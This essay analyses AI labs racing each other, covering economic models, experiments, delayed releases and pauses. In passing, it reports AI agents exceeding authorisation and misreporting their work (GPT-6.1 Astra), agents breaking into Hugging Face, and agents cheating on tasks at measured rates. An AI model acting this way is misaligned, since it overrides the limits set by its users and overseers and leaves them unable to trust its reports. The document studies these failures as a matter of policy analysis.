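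Between the cutoffs, both firms would be better off if they both paced, but neither can bring that about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, then races again once the rival has caught up. It earns about 1.5% less over time than if it had raced throughout. Pacing lasts only if each firm expects the other to pace too, for instance because any firm that stops pacing would set off a permanent race.

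Greater danger therefore makes cooperation easier, as do patience and faster progress in safety. If safety knowledge advanced at 0.9 of full speed, the cutoffs in the table would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. The firms count only their own lost profits, so a risk they consider low could still be far too high for the public.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If a firm's work becomes visible only when it deploys a model six months later, and g = 0.5, a firm that secretly races gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. When the risk is between the cutoffs and never rises above the upper one, pacing works only up to some maximum delay. Real labs keep models private for months, so Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators monitor internal development.

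*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), makes restraint harder in another way, since a firm that stops can't start again. They found that if firms get only very unreliable news of each other's progress, they can keep racing until disaster is certain, because each knows that its rival would notice a halt too late to stop in response. The outcome also depends on how much each firm trusts the other to be rational. With too little trust, both race to disaster in every equilibrium. With somewhat more, they might stop immediately or race forever, and with a lot, an endless race between two rational firms becomes very unlikely.

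Neither paper lets firms choose how much effort to put into safety work, which was the central choice in the earlier models. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safety knowledge grows at the same speed whatever the firms do, so a firm can be careful only by slowing down.

### Three labs in a rapid takeoff

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how racing affects the speed of AI development and the risk of catastrophe. His model covers a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each devote a constant share of their compute to making models more capable, 5% to safety, and the rest to serving customers. In the main scenario, racing labs finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets the same share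 for capabilities at every lab, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

These inputs are scenario assumptions, not estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing labs put half their compute into research, and set the strength of the competition so that they would choose that share.

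Racing labs go faster than they would under a common rule for two reasons. First, they are competing for a commercial prize, and each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by about 1.08, or 2.5 over a year. Second, a catastrophe would destroy all three labs' profits, but each lab considers only the loss of its own. Gan calls this the hazard externality.

Slower work gives safety research more time. Gan calculates how far one more month of delay by every lab must reduce the total danger before a lab would choose to wait:

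under a common rule: r

when N labs race: N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%, which measures the labs' impatience. The contest sensitivity, κ, is 0.075, and the prize's share of the industry's value, π, is one half. With three labs, the requirement is 0.25% under a common rule and about 8.3% in a race. In probability terms, one more month of delay by all three racing labs would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%, but none of them would slow down for that reduction.

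The table shows what happens when Gan removes each cause. The 37 months comes from his formula for the length of the takeoff.

| Conditions | Compute for research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race with both causes | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest, but each lab counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
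| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule. If Gan first makes each lab count all the danger it adds, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap. The average across the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two causes reinforce each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger responds more strongly to any prize. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44%, and the danger that labs ignore (the hazard externality) becomes the larger cause.

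More safety work helps less than one might expect. If every lab uses 25% of its compute for safety instead of 5%, the risk falls from 75% to 54%, but the labs put all their remaining compute into research and race faster. One lab slowing down alone also achieves little. If it cuts its research share to 0.06%, its rivals only cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%, about 27% of the reduction that a common rule would bring. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls that doesn't limit how fast each lab moves.

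The split depends heavily on how Gan set up the model. He assumed a fast race and adjusted the contest to produce it, so the model isn't evidence that labs race that fast. It also can't produce the assumed race if the full-speed risk is below about 12% or the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give a median risk of 5% to 10%, though those answers don't assume a rapid takeoff, which should raise the risk.

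Labs can finish with 0.06% of their compute because Gan assumes that their total compute keeps doubling every six months, growing about 2,900-fold over the 69 months. It's hard to see who would pay for that while models improved so slowly, so the 69 months should not be taken as a forecast. But the basic comparison doesn't depend on these exact numbers. When Gan doubles the length of the full-speed takeoff to 36 months, the racing labs still have a 75% risk, compared with 4% under a common rule.

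### Whether AI is a race at all

All these models give a developer some reward for getting ahead of its rivals. Scott Alexander (2023), in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, objected that few technologies reward the first developer enough to justify racing. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but this did not give his descendants global dominance, and every developed country has electricity. Cars and computers also made some people rich, but the countries that pioneered them did not permanently dominate the others.

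Alexander considered AI more like the stealth bomber than like nuclear weapons, which a country either has or doesn't have. In his view, a country that is two years behind has somewhat worse AI and can catch up by copying or stealing the technology.

Alexander made an exception for a very fast takeoff, in which an AI improves itself so quickly that a lead of a few months becomes an overwhelming advantage overnight. He doubted this would happen while progress depended on large amounts of compute. If it did, he thought there would be no time to check that each new version was still safe, so the winner would probably lose control of its AI. He concluded that people who call AI an ordinary technology have no reason to insist on winning a race, and that people who expect a sudden takeoff should worry most about safety.

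One reply is that even a temporary lead can matter a great deal. The United States was far ahead in making cars and trucks for decades, including during two world wars in which trucks mattered. But it is hard to separate the advantage of leading in one technology from that of having a larger and richer economy. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) support Alexander's side, since they doubt that the winner would necessarily gain a decisive advantage over the losers.

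If Alexander's objection about the size of the prize is right, the models predict a much safer contest. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that doesn't much mind losing has low enmity, and a small lead is then enough for total safety. In Gan's model, the takeoff lasts 55 months instead of 18 when arrival dates don't count in the contest.

The record since 2023 partly supports him, because no lab has kept a long lead. But customers pay a lot for even a short lead, and a prize of this kind is enough for Gan's model. In that model, a lab a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins only 55% of the time, and half of the industry's value doesn't depend on winning.

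Developers also act on their beliefs about the prize, and those beliefs can be wrong. A lab that expects the leaders to pull too far ahead to catch, as Anthropic did in its 2023 pitch to investors, will hurry even if the technology turns out to be like electricity. That expectation is more plausible than when Alexander wrote, because AI now does part of the research at the leading labs. His exception therefore deserves more weight in 2026 than it did in 2023, though compute still limits how fast the labs can move.

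### Rivals, information and openness

The models agree most about the number of rivals. More competitors raise the risk both in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, where labs divide a fixed pool of resources, and in Gan's, where each new lab brings its own. The real industry is somewhere in between, since challengers such as Meta bring new money but compete for the same scarce chips. In Gan's main scenario, extra labs add danger only by making everyone go faster, and the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. If each lab adds its own danger, labs may respond to more competition by slowing down, but the total risk still rises in every case he calculated, from one lab to five. The main exception is Armstrong and colleagues' case in which teams know only their own capability, which describes today's labs poorly.

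The two models disagree about the effect of information partly because they differ in what a lab can do with it. In Armstrong's model, teams choose a safety level once, so a team that discovers a close rival can only cut its precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep responding to each other, which lets each hold the other to a slower pace. Their result seems more relevant to labs that release models every few months. But knowing a rival's pace helps only if the labs are prepared to slow down together. Otherwise, labs that learn how close their rivals are may cut their precautions, as Armstrong's teams do.

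The models differ most on openness. Gan finds that labs would slow to the pace a common rule would set if they all immediately published everything they learned about capabilities. No lab could then get ahead, so speed would no longer help it win the prize. Each lab's research would also move every lab forward, so each would weigh the full danger against its impatience, as it would under a common rule. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, sharing that merely narrows the lead makes the winner less careful. A lead of 0.1 with e = 0.8 allows a safety level of only 0.125. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend sharing discoveries and merging projects, because both could build trust and reduce enmity.

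These results are consistent if partial openness has a different effect from complete openness. Publishing late or incompletely brings followers closer but preserves the advantage of being first, which publishing everything removes. Gan points out that delays and private research would partly restore the race, and that published findings would reach foreign rivals, which his model leaves out. He also counts only the danger of AI escaping its developers' control, so his result doesn't cover people using published methods to build weapons.

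Openness in 2026 is partial, because developers of open-weight models publish a finished model's parameters but not necessarily the methods and data behind it. Jensen and colleagues, drawing on work by Stafford and Trager, describe another kind of sharing, in which a leader gives some of its technology to a follower that agrees to leave the race. That removes a competitor, whereas releasing an open-weight model helps all the followers with no such condition.

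## Evidence on what competition does to safety work

In the models, a close rival makes a developer less careful, but this doesn't show that real developers behave this way. We can't observe how the years since 2023 would have gone with fewer labs. The limited evidence comes from a game with online volunteers, a forecasting exercise that OpenAI ran before it released GPT-4, and the companies' own conduct. Companies seem to skimp on safety work when it would delay a release. But OpenAI has also paused training and cancelled a new model while rivals were close behind, which the simplest race models would not predict.

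### A race between volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished the task. Each person played a company developing a technology in competition with one other player. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, and they could see each other's previous choice, progress, earnings and risk. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more points in each round:

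| Player's choice | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a game lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had got further won a prize of 100 points, and players who tied split it. But a player who won or tied might then suffer a setback and lose everything:

risk of a setback = maximum risk × share of rounds played Unsafe

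The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In a nine-round game with a 90% maximum, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them plays Unsafe once, that player takes a 10% risk of a setback to win the whole prize, and can expect 99 points. If both always play Unsafe, each can expect about 7 points.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that players would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and that players' general taste for risk would influence their choices. Neither prediction held. The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members played Unsafe somewhat more often than the other players.

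Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals. For a player who has just chosen Safe and would otherwise be equally likely to choose either option next, the chance of playing Unsafe rises from 50% to about 65% if the rival has just played Unsafe. In another analysis, which allowed for some pairs playing Unsafe more than others throughout, the chance rises only to about 57%, and the increase narrowly misses statistical significance.

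The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, being one step behind raised a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%. This effect was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left players' first-round choices out of the analysis. By contrast, players who had just chosen Unsafe were estimated to be more likely to choose it again if they were ahead, which may be partly because choosing Unsafe is how players get ahead.

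The experiment also had no group without a rival, so it can't show that competition made anyone less careful. Its rules gave players who were behind less reason to be careful, since a player who lost the race could not suffer a setback. In reality, a trailing company's model can cause a disaster too. The volunteers risked only their own points, while an AI company may endanger the public and has regulators, staff and a reputation to consider. The game does suggest that people with no special taste for risk may still copy a rival's risky choice. The same could happen among companies whose leaders all sincerely worry about safety.

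### OpenAI's forecasts about GPT-4

In its *GPT-4 System Card*, published with the model in March 2023, OpenAI worried that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and speed up AI development, dangers it called "acceleration risk". Before the release, OpenAI recruited forecasters, chosen for their track records in forecasting competitions, to estimate how much GPT-4 would add to this risk. They predicted how changes to the timing, publicity and commercial form of the release would affect measurable signs of acceleration.

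The forecasters expected that delaying GPT-4's release by another six months, or publicising it more quietly than GPT-3, would reduce acceleration. OpenAI did not publish how large the forecasters thought these effects would be.

OpenAI had already spent six months on safety research and testing, partly because of this concern, but it didn't wait the further six months and gave no reason. It doubted that quieter publicity would help much, because recent releases had shown that news of a new ability spreads anyway when anyone can try it. In any case, its main partner, Microsoft, was seeking publicity. Microsoft had launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine five weeks before GPT-4's release, and later confirmed that the chatbot ran on GPT-4. At the launch, Microsoft's chief executive said he wanted people to know that his company had made Google dance.

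OpenAI also looked at how GPT-4 might affect international stability and concluded that the most likely effect was more demand for competing products in other countries. It listed factors that could speed up a race, including government innovation policies, know-how passing between scientists and, more surprisingly, existing export-control agreements.

Nobody can check the main forecast, because the delay never happened. OpenAI called its method experimental, and forecasters with good records on elections or wars may be no better than others at predicting how AI labs react to one another. Still, people OpenAI considered experts had told it that a delay would ease the race, and it went ahead without delaying. A delay would have meant giving up half a year of sales for a benefit that went mostly to others.

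### Shorter tests and missing reports

People judged later releases against the six months spent on GPT-4. In April 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since then. The Financial Times had reported that testers now got days for work that once took months.

Developers have also published safety reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without one, arguing that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its report about six weeks later.

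OpenAI's best-known unmet promise, made in July 2023, was to give a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. Journalists reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to this and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Both of the team's leaders left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

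These cases are consistent with labs cutting corners to keep up, but they have other possible explanations. A company with a popular product needs chips for its customers even if it has no rivals. Labs also release models much more often than in 2023, and a small update needs less testing than a new model. In April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees told a court that the company's planned restructuring would encourage it to cut more corners, but their argument was about the profit motive, which a monopolist would also have.

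### Clauses about rivals

Some labs take rivals' behaviour into account in their safety frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It promises to "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed", announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in the same update.

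The clause may not last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, but OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 edition when it rated Astra on 1 September.

There is a reasonable case for such a clause. If anyone can download a model that will help with an attack, a second company that refuses the same request mostly just sends the user elsewhere. The danger is that when the least careful lab drops a safeguard, every lab with a similar clause can lower its own safeguards to just above that lab's level, much as the volunteers copied each other's Unsafe choices. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are "comparable". The requirement to announce a change does offer protection, though, because outsiders usually can't see when a lab quietly shortens its tests.

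Google DeepMind and Anthropic have taken similar positions to OpenAI's. Google DeepMind warned in February 2025 that its use of its own safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Anthropic's promise to delay a dangerous model now depends on how close its competitors are.

OpenAI promises in its charter that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. OpenAI repeated the promise in the GPT-4 system card. Three labs now alternate in the lead, and none has stopped competing to help another.

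### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

Competition does not always lead a lab to release its newest model as soon as it works. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done.

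OpenAI scrapped Astra 6.1 a day before its developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic in response, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). Jackson gives OpenAI credit but thinks that no private company should be making this decision. OpenAI's competitors might take advantage of the delay, and Jackson thinks the temptation to ignore safety concerns is especially strong for Google, SpaceX and Meta, which were trailing at the time.

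OpenAI's sacrifice was also limited. It said it would build later versions on the same base model, so it kept most of the value of what it had spent on training. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which put the delay at weeks rather than a full model generation. The faults were also bad for business, since few companies want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, so a lab with no interest in catastrophic risk might have made the same choice.

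OpenAI's pauses in August are better evidence of restraint, because they delayed research as well as a product. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI announced the slowdown days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to carry on. In a simple race model, OpenAI would have kept going at that point.

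But OpenAI paused after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a break-in it didn't discover for a week, according to Fortune (2026). Until then, its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models could use tools. Both labs were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which made another break-in more expensive. OpenAI seems to have slowed down more because it had just seen what could go wrong than because of its position in the race.

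OpenAI has since made its safety work easier for outsiders to check. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. The pilot has rules on publication, conflicts of interest and disputes. A lab that planned to cut corners on safety would have little reason to invite outside assessors, although OpenAI can presumably end the voluntary pilot at any time. Also in November 2026, Anthropic chose to delay training its next model.

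### Whether leaders or laggards are more careful

If pressure comes from being behind, trailing companies should be the least careful. Two independent comparisons fit this prediction. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk and helped fund the race experiment, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade companies on their safety practices. The table uses the December 2025 edition. The other figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026 and which shows how often AI agents cheated on their tasks across 25 scenarios.

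| Company | General ability in late 2026 | Safety Index grade | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | First | C+ | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | Second | C+ | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google | Third | C | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| SpaceX | Behind the top three | D | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba also received a D or D−. The leaders did better, but not well, and no company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses people.

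This evidence doesn't show that falling behind makes a company careless. The leading labs have more money for safety teams, and Anthropic's founders set out to build a lab focused on safety before it had any position to defend. Companies get credit in the index for published policies, so a company that does careful work without describing it scores lower. Being careful might also help a lab get ahead, because customers prefer agents that don't cheat and some researchers prefer employers who take the risks seriously.

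The cheating rates measure how models behave, which depends only partly on how hard a company worked on safety. Google faced the same competitive pressures with both of its models, yet their rates were 8.0% and 62.8%, a wider gap than the one between Gemini 4 Neon and Grok 4.7. Flash is Google's line of smaller, cheaper models, so size or the amount of training may explain much of the difference.

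Following one company as its position changes would be more informative, because its founders and culture stay roughly the same. OpenAI is the best case. It tested GPT-4 for six months when it had a long lead, and reportedly shortened its tests as others caught up, which fits the idea that close rivals make a lab less careful. But in 2026, when Anthropic was level with it or ahead, OpenAI paused training and cancelled a release. By then its models were far more dangerous and one of its tests had ended in a real break-in, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of competition.

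### What safety work costs

How strongly competition discourages safety work depends partly on how much that work costs. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), Scott Alexander estimated the cost of American bills that require large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test for dangerous abilities and report what they find. He put the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that do such tests, at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work and guessed that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most a thousandth to the cost of training.

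People at AI labs told Alexander that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total of about 1% of training costs. He added perhaps another 1% for demands likely to come next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. If the United States could otherwise train a model ten times as large as China's best, these laws would reduce that to about 9.8 times.

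The percentage depends on what counts as training. Alexander's figure for GPT-6 is far above the cost of any known final run, and $25 million of testing would be 16% of the cost of a $160 million run. But a lab's whole compute budget better shows what it can afford. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion in 2026, and 1% of that is $500 million. Anthropic took in $25 million of revenue about every three hours in the third quarter. For a start-up that has raised $1 billion in total, $25 million is a noticeable expense, which gives smaller challengers another reason to test less.

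The leading developers have less time to spare than money. Because training compute grows about fivefold a year, a developer that loses 1% of its compute falls about two days behind, and a two-week pause sets it back as much as losing 6% would. OpenAI needed only about three weeks to match Claude Mythos Preview on the UK's simulated network, so two weeks can be most of a lead. OpenAI has said that its own pause hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

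Compute for safety is no longer trivial either. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it monitors, which is the compute models use to generate text and actions. If half of a lab's useful compute went to monitored inference, monitoring would increase its compute needs by 10%, a one-off loss of about three weeks. Alexander's 1% covers testing and disclosure, and the safeguards for a model at the Critical level clearly require more.

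Safety work doesn't always delay a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes isolated systems during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and protections against misuse after release. A lab can do much of this while training continues. Finding a serious fault at the end, as happened with GPT-6.1, is the most disruptive part because the lab then has to choose between fixing the fault and keeping the release date. Competition probably does the most damage at that point.

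Some safety work saves time. Alexander points out that better security also makes models harder for spies to steal, and that modest rules now might prevent a panicked crackdown after an accident. OpenAI might have avoided its two-week pause if it had isolated its training systems before its agents got into Hugging Face.

### Which accidents competition helps prevent

Competition can also make products safer. A customer whose coding agent deletes a database can switch to another company the same day, so each lab has a strong reason to prevent such failures. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, also credits competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

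Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that market forces add to the threat of lawsuits in disciplining companies when a risk is small or a product harms its buyers, but provide too little discipline when a rare disaster harms people who aren't customers. Those people can't take their business elsewhere, and buyers have no record of past disasters by which to compare companies.

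The law does not fully correct this, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected loss to society is $5 billion, but the owners can lose at most their $1 trillion, so their expected loss is $1 billion. They would refuse to spend $2 billion on removing the danger, even though doing so would leave society $3 billion better off.

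Trout finds several other reasons for AI companies to do too little about catastrophic risk. They are competing for market share in what they see as a fight for survival, so they favour research that improves the product. Safety research has large upfront costs, and rivals can use the results for free. A disaster at one company would damage the whole industry's reputation, so each company bears only part of the harm from its own carelessness. Young industries also attract overconfident founders, and the most optimistic are the most likely to press ahead.

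OpenAI's conduct in 2026 fits this distinction fairly well. Before releasing GPT-6.1, it caught faults that would have annoyed paying customers. It extended its monitoring to the relevant training runs only after the break-in at Hugging Face, which harmed an outside company. One case of each kind is weak evidence, but learning from accidents is a poor method when the first one could kill thousands of people.

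Trout proposes making the few leading developers insure themselves against catastrophe, ideally through a specialised insurer they jointly own. The insurer could charge careless members more, inspect their work and pay for safety research that no single company would fund. Trout thinks such an insurer is unlikely to appear unless governments require the cover. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

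## Attempts to slow the race and whether they change who arrives first

Insurance would make carelessness more expensive, but developers could still go as fast as they liked. A developer that wants more time for safety work can slow down alone, promise to slow down if its rivals do, or accept a rule that binds them all. By early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each held back training for a few weeks. The heads of the main American labs had backed the idea of slowing down together, and six companies had signed a safety accord at the White House, but no rule limited anyone's speed.

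### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic planned to start pretraining its next model in November 2026 but delayed the start by at least six weeks, to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), revealed the delay on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company had raised the security and alignment standards it requires before training a new generation of models, and it needed time to meet them. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from training and running frontier models to alignment and related work.

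The six-week delay will probably do little to postpone dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, tested the delay in a model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that dangerous capabilities arrived a median of two to three days later in the model, about a twentieth of the six weeks, though Lifland considers this estimate slightly too low. The effect is presumably small because Anthropic's other research continues, and the run that starts in January can use whatever staff discover in the meantime.

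Anthropic also promised that, for the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The delays accumulate because the wait applies to every such model. Lifland estimates that if this policy stayed in place throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

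In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) judged the 14 days far from adequate, comparing Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining other models and needed its chips for the later stages anyway. Another replied that somebody would expose a fake pause. Outside evaluators have begun working with Anthropic inside the company and would be better placed to judge.

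### When slowing down costs a leader first place

A delay could change who builds dangerous AI first, even if it barely changes when that AI arrives. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A rival as close behind as OpenAI was after Mythos Preview could overtake Anthropic in that time.

A leading developer can give up only as much time as its lead before a follower catches up. With a three-month lead, it can stop for three months or work at three-quarters speed for a year. Either way, it gains three months for safety work. In practice it may have a little longer, because followers copy the leader's methods and train on its outputs, and they have less to copy when it slows down.

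The delay may also have set back Anthropic's research less than its releases. If the AI Futures Project's estimate is roughly right, the company gave up days of progress towards dangerous capabilities, while customers may wait weeks longer for its next model. Anthropic could afford the delay because it had raised $81 billion in the largest stock-market debut on record 11 days before the announcement (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). By one commenter's estimate, OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn, so the delay may not have changed which company was ahead.

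How much it matters if a leader loses first place depends on who takes it. The same commenter used rough numbers to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If AI had an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic built it quickly, and a 60% chance if anyone else did, stopping would lower the chance of a good outcome.

With these numbers, slowing down can still be the better choice. Suppose Anthropic has an even chance of arriving first, and more care would raise its chance of doing the job well from 80% to 90%, while its closest rival's chance is 60%. If Anthropic hurries, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70%. If it takes more care, the overall chance is at least as high as long as it still arrives first at least a third of the time. If the rival's chance were also 80%, slowing down would not reduce the overall chance, even if Anthropic came second.

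OpenAI is the most likely to benefit from a short delay at Anthropic. The two did similarly well in outside safety comparisons, so if OpenAI took the lead, the leading developer would probably not be much less careful. A delay long enough for SpaceX to catch up would be riskier, because SpaceX did much worse in those comparisons.

Amodei gives another reason to stay in front, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says those companies then take much more interest in those practices. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also makes its rivals race towards superintelligence, and considers even Anthropic's best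 practices badly inadequate.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

A developer that won't slow down alone can state in advance the conditions under which it would. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any value-aligned, safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first. It feared that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It left the details to case-by-case agreements.

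If OpenAI kept this promise, two competitors would become one, and the leader would have less reason to hurry. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is close enough and shares its values. The promise also covers only a rival that gets close before OpenAI does. When several labs are nearly level, each can believe it will be first, so the promise is least likely to take effect in the kind of race it was meant to prevent.

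OpenAI came closest to joining a rival in November 2023, when its board dismissed Sam Altman and, according to press reports at the time, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about merging the two companies. Amodei declined, and Altman returned within days. The reports did not suggest that the board was acting on the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first.

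### The 2023 pause letter

Eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Under the proposal, the pause had to be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, and governments would impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit.

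The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. More than 30,000 people eventually joined them, but the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

No leading lab announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he didn't present this as a response to the letter. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Musk launched xAI in July, before the proposed six-month pause would have ended.

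If everyone had complied with the pause, OpenAI would have given up the most. Its rivals could have kept training up to GPT-4's level while OpenAI waited, which might have halved its one-year lead. A pause at the leader's level narrows the lead, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a narrower lead leaves the winner less room to be careful once the race resumes.

Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares alignment research on the models of that time to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can learn much more from them. He believes an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

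### Pacing the frontier

In 2026, calls for restraint increasingly came from lab employees. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that every company and country is under strong pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools the world would need to slow automated AI research if it had to, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI responded that it agreed the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

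Amodei went further on 12 September, writing that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by how OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

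Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to taking the first step on its own, but Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination between companies would need government support.

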